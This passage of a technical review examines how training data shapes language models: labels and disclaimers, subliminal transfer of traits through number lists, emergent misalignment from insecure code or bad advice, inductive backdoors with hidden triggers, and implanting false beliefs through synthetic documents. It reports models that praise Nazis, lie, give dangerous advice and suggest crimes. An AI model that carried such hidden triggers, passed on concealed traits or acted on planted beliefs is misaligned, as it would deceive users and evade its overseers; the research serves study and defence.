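The more worrying result for finetuning is that the tag gave less protection when Maini and colleagues introduced it only at the instruction-tuning stage. After the mathematics finetuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tag was used from pretraining onward. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model given the tag late had ordinary pretraining and apparently lacked the rewritten text and refusals too. But Korbak and colleagues saw the same pattern without that complication. Their models produced 0.0013 pieces of personal information per character with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered only the second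 half of training, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth.

### Toxic data that made correction easier

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text is worth keeping even without a label. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for prompts about minority groups.

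| Correction | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Finetuning on preferences between answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means changing the numbers inside the model while it generates text. The researchers find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to toxicity and push the model away from it.

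The researchers suggest that bad data may help by giving a model a more distinct direction for toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for concept $i$, its entanglement is the largest value of $|v_i \cdot v_j|$ over all other concepts $j$. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity slightly better from the larger models' internal activations after those models had trained on 4chan posts.

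The benefit of the extra toxic data depends on how the model is corrected. Without correction, the data made the model more toxic, and it improved the results of ordinary finetuning on example answers by less than two points. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting normal text, especially the one trained on 4chan posts. Above 10% toxic data, adding more made steering less effective again, though the steered models were still less toxic than the one trained on clean data.

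### Learning which sources to trust

These experiments are about how a model writes, but a label on false content would also need to affect what the model believes. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested this by finetuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about 4,000 famous people.

The researchers replaced names with random strings, so a question might ask what "xyz" did for a living. Separate training examples defined these strings, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers elsewhere in the data, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to the question about work was "queen." Definitions with the unreliable tag always named the wrong person. Nothing in the data explained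 the tags, so the model could learn the difference only by connecting definitions with answers.

The second round of finetuning used definitions of new strings, with no questions, and this time the definitions were correct under both tags. The researchers then asked the model about the new strings without the tags.

The model answered better when the definition had come with the reliable tag. In the first round of training, it had learned how much to learn from definitions with each tag in the second, although nothing in the training procedure rewarded this. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. They describe the differences across 20 runs as "small but significant." The differences were larger when they asked the model directly whose name a string stood for. The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with model size.

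One possible explanation is that the first round changes how the weights respond to each tag. After that round, a training step on a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights closer to the direction that would improve the matching answers. The researchers think this explains only part of the effect. They also can't explain why, on the direct questions, the model did even better with definitions under a third tag that it had never seen.

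Two results limit how far a developer could rely on such tags. In the first round, false definitions slightly lowered the model's scores compared with having no definitions, so the model absorbed some of what the unreliable tag marked. The researchers also varied how often each tag was right, and at 95% the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. A false claim could therefore do more harm if it entered the corpus under a trusted label. The data was artificial, which the researchers list among the study's main limitations.

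### Cutting or flagging unfamiliar claims

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared removal and labeling on ordinary finetuning data. The paper studied how accurate training answers can make a model less truthful. If the answers are full of details that the model didn't learn in pretraining, it may learn to supply such details whether or not it knows them.

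Their method first splits each training answer into single claims and measures how uncertain the model is about each one. For every token in a claim, it looks at the alternatives the model considers likely and computes

$$\text{CCP}(x) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of these values. If the model gives substantial probability to several populations for Paris, a claim about the city's population gets high uncertainty. The most uncertain quarter of claims count as unfamiliar.

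UNITcut removes the unfamiliar claims and has a language model rewrite what is left. UNITref keeps the original answer and adds a closing passage that lists the claims the model is unsure about. If there are more than ten, UNITref replaces the list with a statement of doubt about most of the answer.

Wu and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on a collection of long answers written by people, then had it write biographies. With the original data, 50.2% of its claims were true. UNITcut raised this to 70.5% but made the biographies less informative. Their win rate for informativeness against a reference model, counting a tie as half a win, fell from 15.6% to 10.0%. With UNITref, 49.8% of claims were true and the win rate was 15.8%, so the answers themselves hardly changed. In the same test, UNITcut raised the truthfulness of the larger Qwen2.5 14B by only about five points.

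UNITref may have changed so little because its warning comes after the claims. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so a warning at the end can't affect how the model learns the claims above it. Conditional training puts its marker before the text, where it can affect how the model learns what follows.

UNITref's closing passage could still help readers if it identified the false claims, but it did little better than guessing. Llama's warnings scored 54.2% at separating false claims from true ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Even the best threshold for the uncertainty measure would have reached only 64.5%, because a model's uncertainty can be low for a false claim or high for a true one.

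### What a label needs in order to work

Most of these methods rely on the model seeing enough labeled examples to learn what the label means, and on the label being available again when the model answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method is a partial exception, since its tags had an effect without appearing in the test questions, but the model still had to learn the tags first. It trained on about 1,000 strings for each tag, with five questions per string, and went through them 20 times.

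A finetuning corpus may be too small to teach a model what a new marker means. When Korbak and colleagues added their markers to an already trained model, each marker's embedding started as roughly the average of all the other tokens' embeddings, with no meaning of its own. A disclaimer in ordinary words avoids this problem because the model has already learned those words, but it may still learn the claim as if the warning weren't there.

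Labels that a model hasn't trained on can have little effect, even when the model is told to consider them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers gave AI agents corrupted search results with and without reliability ratings. The agents accepted 81.9% of the results that had no rating, 83.4% of those rated "High" and 78.0% of those rated "Low".

A model may also learn something from the label that the developer didn't intend. Cui and colleagues' model solved 36.0% of the problems in one test when asked for code with the "high" label, and 44.8% when asked for "medium-low" code. Only about 3.5% of the training code had the top rating, and much of that top-rated code had a narrow, formulaic style, which the model seems to have learned along with the quality.

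In the same study, a model trained with labels scored 48.5% on a mathematics test when given the label "high" at answer time. With no label, it scored 35.2%, below the 38.9% scored by a model trained without any labels.

Conditional training also teaches the model the content of the bad text. A company that runs its own model can stop users from adding the "bad" marker to a prompt, but anyone with a copy of the weights can add it. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for removal when the content is dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for a weapon.

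Developers also have to decide what to label before training starts. Castillo and colleagues try to avoid this by using 844 general features of text. They feed these to a model with three billion parameters through a separate channel that prompts can't overwrite. The model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable models. But the channel has to be there from the start of pretraining, so a customer who finetunes someone else's model can't add it.

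## The case for judging data by its effect on the model

Reading a training example can be a poor way to predict how it will change a model. In the training step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, the change depends on both the example and the model's current weights, so the same example can change two models in different ways. Ten thousand examples that each move a model slightly in the same direction can together change its behavior, even if nobody would object to any one of them. A filter that classifies every example correctly can therefore still miss the effect of the whole dataset.

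*Follow the Gradient* points out that the examples earlier work found to damage safety contained nothing overtly harmful, so toxicity filters and LLM judges often miss such data. Its method selects rows by their gradients, the direction in which each row would push the model's weights. Removing those rows cut the success rate of one automated attack by up to 22% compared with ordinary training, and worked better than removing the rows an LLM judge rated worst. The researchers suspect that records of failed tool calls caused some of the damage.

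### Subliminal learning

The most striking evidence for judging data by its effect comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Subliminal learning means that a trait passes from one model to another through generated data with no visible connection to the trait. The experiments all follow the same steps:

1. Start with a language model and give a copy of it some trait, by prompting or finetuning. This copy is the teacher.
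2. Have the teacher generate data on a narrow, unrelated task.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. Finetune the original model on what is left. This is the student. Then test the student for the trait.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers in a strict format, so the student trained on nothing but sequences such as "285, 574, 384". According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students then named owls as their favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for models without that training. One control student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, which rules out number lists in general as the cause. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher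 wrote code instead of numbers.

Harmful behavior passed between models in the same way as the preference for owls. In one test, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after finetuning on insecure code, meaning that it gave malicious or harmful answers on many subjects. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the filter kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A developer would probably consider that a high-quality dataset. The student trained on it still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

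Cloud and colleagues searched their data for traces of the traits that their filters had missed. They asked language models to classify the data, read many examples themselves, and tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. The failure of in-context learning suggests that a model can learn something from training on text that it can't learn from reading the same text in a prompt.

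The effect also depended on which model was the student. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a hidden code for "owl," any capable model might have learned it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The order of the numbers mattered too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal.

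Subliminal learning takes far more data than the ten harmful examples that broke older models' safeguards. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of generated examples. A few examples from a bad teacher model are therefore unlikely to pass on a trait this way, but a corpus written mostly by one teacher could. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider traits such as favorite animals simplistic and want more research on whether complex traits transfer.

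### A small step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small training step that gives it a trait, and the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on any data. The theorem shows that the student's step either moves it closer to the teacher on the trait or leaves it where it was.

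The argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs have moved by about $J\Delta_T$. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write it, the student's first step is then proportional to

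$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^\top J \Delta_T$$

with $\alpha > 0$. To see whether the two changes point the same way, take their inner product:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative. The teacher's change was itself a step downhill on some loss $L_T$, which is low when a model has the trait, so $\Delta_T = -\beta \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ with $\beta > 0$. The student's step therefore changes its own trait loss by approximately

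$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

even though nothing in the student's training measured that loss.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the data doesn't matter. Suppose the model's preference for owls rises with $b$ and doesn't depend on $a$, and its output on number lists is $a + 0.1b$. If the teacher's $b$ increases by 1, its output on numbers rises by 0.1. Training the student to match that output changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so with learning rate $\alpha$, $a$ rises by $0.1\alpha$ and $b$ by $0.01\alpha$. Most of the change goes into $a$, but the student's preference for owls still rises slightly. Now suppose the output is $a - 0.1b$ instead. The teacher's output falls by 0.1, and training lowers the student's $a$ by $0.1\alpha$ but still raises $b$ by $0.01\alpha$. The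 sign of $b$'s influence cancels because it affects both the change in the teacher's output and the student's update to $b$.

This works only because the teacher and the student started with the same weights. If they hadn't, their outputs on number lists would also differ for reasons unrelated to owls, and closing that gap could move $b$ in either direction.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer. If the outputs on the training data don't depend on the weights that matter for the trait, $J\Delta_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing about it. Zhang and Chen demonstrated this with small image classifiers that recognized both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, essentially none of the confusion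 passed to the student. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less. (Their main subject was quantum neural networks, which passed on nearly all of it.)

The theorem also covers only one small step. Real finetuning takes thousands, and after the first, the student is no longer at the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts. They used a digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, so it never trained on a digit or a digit label. Over 100 runs, the student recognized 55% of digits on average, compared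 with about 10% for guessing.

The student's updates pointed slightly toward digit recognition on about 78% of the steps. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was only 0.0075, so anyone who looked at a single update would have dismissed the overlap as noise. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that component whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

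Meaningless data is not necessarily safe, and random noise may even pass on a trait better than meaningful data does. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that structured images exercise only some of a network's internal dimensions, while noise exercises all of them and so reveals more of what the teacher has learned.

### How number lists carry a preference

The theorem doesn't explain why a language model trained on number lists acquires a preference it can express in words, or why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations, its internal numbers, to change its behavior. The researchers argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector,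 and that the student learns a similar vector.

They measured the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[ h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x) \right]$$

where $h$ is the model's activations and $x$ is a request for numbers. The student's vector is the average change that finetuning makes to the same activations. In students trained on a teacher's numbers, the change lined up more and more with the teacher's vector as training went on. In a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1.

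The researchers then removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it generated numbers, leaving the trait prompt in place, and the student learned almost none of the trait. The trait did transfer when they replaced the prompt with the vector. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of the trait.

On this account, adding a vector that makes a model talk about cats also slightly changes the numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A filter removes every mention of cats but leaves the altered numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers teaches it the vector, and with it the liking for cats. A different model doesn't learn the same vector from the same numbers, because the vector affects each model's numbers differently.

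The explanation also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on each of three models. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering couldn't make the untrained model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs as its favorite, and none of those preferences passed to students. Students also learned random vectors, but these produced no recognizable trait.

This account has gaps. The student's vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen. In the researchers' experiments, the preference transferred only with both LoRA and an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* differ on how much the effect depends on LoRA.

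A broader explanation, called log-linearity, comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It describes the probabilities a model gives to whole answers and ignores the model's inner workings. Let $s$ be a system prompt, which is a standing instruction such as "You really love owls," and let $r$ be a response to a request $p$. The hypothesis is that

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

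where $\phi$ turns the instruction into a vector, $\psi$ turns the request and response into another, and the brackets mean their inner product. Subtracting the same expression with no system prompt gives

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\ \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

The left side measures how much more likely the response becomes when the model has the instruction. For most training examples it isn't exactly zero, even if the example has nothing to do with owls. Finetuning pushes the model along the sum of the $\psi$ vectors, so small correlations can add up.

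As a hypothetical example, suppose each row pushes the model toward owls by 0.05 on average, with random variation of about 1 from row to row. That push is too small to detect in a single row. Over 10,000 independent rows, the average push adds up to 500, while the random variation grows only to about 100, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of rows.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary preference data, in which each row has a better and a worse answer to the same request. They removed rows directly related to a target behavior, then trained models on the remaining rows that correlated most strongly with it. Without any system prompt, the finetuned models favored a certain animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler, or replied in a language that was absent from the dataset, according to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on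 the work by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026). The researchers had only chosen which rows to keep, and no teacher with a hidden trait had written them. Shetty, Syla and Li conclude that screening examples in isolation may not reveal what a model will learn from a dataset.

In both explanations, a trait is a direction and finetuning moves the model along it. They differ most on whether models share these directions. Blank and colleagues attribute the traces in the numbers to quirks of one model, which explains why the owl numbers didn't work on Qwen. The log-linear account assumes that $\psi$ is roughly the same for all models, and the selected preference data did affect students from other model families. But if $\psi$ were exactly the same, the owl numbers should have worked across families too. Perhaps $\psi$ is much more similar across models for ordinary conversation than for random-looking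 numbers, though that is only a guess.

The two settings also respond differently to LoRA's rank, which limits how complex the change to the weights can be. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, transfer from number lists needed much less data at low ranks than at high ones, while transfer from the selected preference data grew with rank, so a single mechanism may not explain both.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* proposes modeling the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a bias into an arbitrary pattern. Only a student with the same starting weights can recover the bias from that pattern. This account fits the failure of shuffled numbers to transmit the bias, but it less easily explains preference data that works on several model families.

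Which of these explanations is right affects what a developer needs to check. If the traces are peculiar to one model, it helps to know which model wrote the data and whether it shares a base model with the student. But if ordinary rows can add up to a trait in many models, knowing the source of the rows isn't enough.

### Emergent misalignment

Unlike the data in subliminal learning, which contains nothing for a filter to find, the data that causes emergent misalignment has a real flaw, but the harm spreads far beyond it. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security vulnerabilities that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

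*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a finetuned model that sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing in its finetuning data concerned politics, medicine or history. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose on all six of its tests. It rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and 13.4 on a general alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that finetuning on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned, although other researchers have failed to reproduce the effect in some models.

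The original experiment had two controls. In the first, a model trained on secure code for the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned, so learning to write code wasn't the cause. In the second, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. That model didn't seem to become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing insecure code.

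Dubiński and colleagues later found a problem with the second control. When they worded the test questions like the training requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o hardly changed, at 0.3%. The comparison still shows that identical answers can have very different effects depending on the request, and a filter that checks only the answers would miss this difference.

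Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers caused none. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

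Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The researchers say the obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones had more technical detail. The errors hardest to screen out may therefore do at least as much harm as obvious ones, though the difference was small and may partly reflect how the researchers graded absurd answers.

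Wang and colleagues think finetuning strengthens a persona that the model learned in pretraining. A model trained on fiction and online abuse can imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. When the finetuning data contains bad advice, making the model more like a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes that advice more likely. The model also takes on the character's other traits.

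To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models.

The researchers also saw broad misalignment when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, so no teacher's text could have carried the trait. This makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for the misalignment that followed finetuning on bad answers, which a model prompted to be wrong had written.

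### Harmless facts that add up

A filter could in principle catch every bad answer in those experiments. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026), describes a dataset that would be much harder to filter. It has 90 personal facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless, and none identifies Hitler. A model finetuned on them took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

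In the version that Dubiński and colleagues used, the 90 examples made up about 3% of the dataset, and the rest was ordinary instructions and school mathematics. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When test prompts included that instruction, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the instruction it behaved normally, so a routine test of the finished model would have found nothing wrong.

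The same paper includes examples in which the training data doesn't describe a villain. A model trained on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the 19th century and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. If the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

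*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a similar effect in Qwen3 14B. The training data only matched numbers with places, sometimes under old German names such as Danzig. The model began to produce unprompted German nationalism and text about the imperial and Nazi eras.

In each case, the model seems to have inferred who would say such things. A sensible reader might infer the same from the whole list, but a filter that reads one row at a time can't.

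### Would a strict filter reject this data?

Supporters of removal can fairly reply that some of these datasets are visibly bad. Insecure code has vulnerabilities that a security scanner or a competent reviewer could find, and no developer should train a medical assistant on advice to avoid doctors. Toxicity is the wrong thing to check for in such data, so a toxicity filter would pass it. Training on Wang and colleagues' correct answers caused no misalignment, which supports checking for accuracy.

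Direct evidence supports this reply. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each harmful example contributed to emergent misalignment, then retrained models on filtered data to test the estimates. Some of their methods traced how each example influenced a particular model. A plain harmfulness score, which needed no access to the model's internals, also identified influential examples.

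The filter may not need to be perfect. When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the models showed misalignment in tests only once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. If half of a corpus is bad and a filter catches 90% of the bad rows without removing any good ones, the bad share falls to about 9%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a prompt told them to format their replies as Python strings. A small share of bad data may therefore look safe partly because the test questions don't bring out the misalignment.

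The reply is weaker for subtle errors, because a filter needs expert knowledge to recognize them. It also assumes that the harm is in the rows that look harmful. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers finetuned models on synthetic records of AI agents at work. A model had written some of these records in response to a prompt asking for harmful actions. Filtering out the harmful actions didn't remove the misalignment. The researchers suspect that the prompt had affected the rest of the records, perhaps through the choice of tools or the order the agents used them in, but they didn't establish which.

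A stricter content filter is least useful against subliminal learning, because the rows have no flaw to find. A developer can still check where the data came from. Many of the corpora described earlier contain answers from other companies' models, which probably don't share a base with the student. The risk is greater when a company trains a model on the outputs of another built from the same base. Cloud and colleagues worry about a teacher that has learned to cheat on its training tasks, because training on its reasoning could pass on that habit even when every step looks sound.

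## Whether a disclaimer changes what a model learns

A false document can pass a filter because someone has marked it as false. A language model that reads "none of this happened" above a story in a prompt can usually tell that the story is false. People who label such documents instead of removing them assume that a model *trained* on them will also learn that the stories are false. When researchers tested this with warnings in ordinary words, the models mostly learned the stories as if they were true.

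### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know how firmly a model holds a false fact that researchers have deliberately taught it. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on many generated documents that all treat one claim as true. Their 24 false claims fell into four groups:

- Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
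- Subtle claims sound plausible but are technically wrong. One was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some claims concern events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Others concern events after the cutoff, so nothing in the model's training data contradicts them. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

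For each claim, the researchers finetuned a copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The web texts helped stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

A model can repeat a claim without using it, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief in three ways. First, they set tasks where the claim was relevant but the prompt didn't mention it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the belief, either by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue with it for four turns. Third, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to separate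 true statements from false ones, and checked how it classified the implanted claim.

The models used most of the claims in their work and defended them in arguments, and the probe classified them as true. A stricter probe could still distinguish most of these claims from real facts, but not the most plausible ones. Letting Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, reason for longer made almost no difference, and the claims were at least as robust in larger models as in smaller ones. The egregious claims were less robust. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

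The researchers also put the claims in the prompt without changing the weights. The prompted models used the claims in their work too, but often dropped them when challenged. So the same information can be less persistent in a model that reads it in a prompt than in one trained on it.

### The same documents with a warning

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with warnings at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into training data to make models believe something false. Another also summarized the story and listed which parts were untrue. A third attributed the document to a country called "Makebelievistan".

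All of these warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The result was the same when the researchers used conversations instead of documents and put the warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the warnings and identified the documents as false. On most topics, the original Llama model rated the documents as obviously machine-written even without a warning, yet training on them changed its answers. The researchers suggest that during training, a model either doesn't use its ability to recognize unreliable documents, or uses it and absorbs the content anyway.

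Training models on a description of the technique beforehand didn't protect them either. The researchers first trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about implanting beliefs through synthetic documents, and those models learned the false claims just as well.

The models also believed the claims about equally whether the researchers attributed the documents to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The tags in Krasheninnikov's experiments did affect how much a model learned, but those models had first been trained with the tags, while Slocum's models had no earlier training with the names in the documents.

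### Editing the gradient instead of the text

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, calls this problem Negation Neglect, a term from Mayne and colleagues (2026). According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. The documents began and ended with emphatic statements that none of it had happened, but the models still learned the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model trained on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden misbehaved almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

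In Penman's own tests with Qwen3 8B, models trained on documents marked as fictional treated the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman's solution removes the warnings and adds a correction $\hat r$ to the gradient $g$ that updates the LoRA weights $\phi$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,(g + \hat r)$$

The formula leaves out Adam's rescaling of the step. A set of small networks called Goggles computes $\hat r$. Each network attaches to one LoRA module and reads the module's input activations, the gradient at its output, and what the module already contributes. The networks are active only during training, so the result is an ordinary LoRA.

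The Goggles have to learn what correction to make, and Penman trains them with two nested loops:

1. The inner loop finetunes a LoRA on false documents, with the Goggles correcting each step.
2. The finetuned model then answers questions about the documents. Its next-token probabilities are compared with those of a teacher, which is the original model with a prompt explaining that the content is fictional.
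3. The outer loop adjusts the Goggles to bring the two sets of probabilities closer. A second comparison, on unrelated questions, keeps the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

Tracing the effect of every inner step would take too much memory, so the outer loop replays only a few short stretches of three steps each. The training data covered about 4,000 made-up subjects, plus four of the six scenarios from Mayne and colleagues. Penman held out the other two for testing, the Sheeran story and one about an invented dentist in Portland. Two more tests used 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. Penman also trained a second set of Goggles whose teacher attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

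The table shows how often each model gave a coherent answer that treated the claim as false.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

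On average across the four tests, the warnings did no better than leaving the documents unmarked. Penman's headline figure for Goggles, 91%, matches the average of both versions, but the "fictional" version alone averages 88%. Scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error of the original model's.

In-context distillation, the last row, uses a similar teacher more directly. While the student trains on the false documents, a second loss moves its answers closer to those of a model whose prompt explains that the documents are fictional. This worked at least as well as Goggles on the dentist test and about as well on the Sheeran test, where the paper's appendix gives 90% instead of 95%. But the method needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject. Penman skipped the other two tests because their 74 subjects would have required about 1,000 questions.

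Training one set of Goggles took about 190 processor-hours, or 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100s. Penman could then apply the set to new documents without a teacher. A developer would probably prefer distillation for including one false story but might prefer Goggles for including thousands. However, each set works with only one base model, one LoRA setup and one message about the documents, and it fails if the later finetuning uses a lower learning rate than the Goggles were trained with. Penman tested Goggles only on a model with eight billion parameters.

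Both methods work only if someone already knows which documents are false, so they can't replace a filter. But they show that a model can learn both what a document claims and that the claim is false, though ordinary training on the warnings apparently doesn't teach it to connect the two.

### How the loss can fall without the warning

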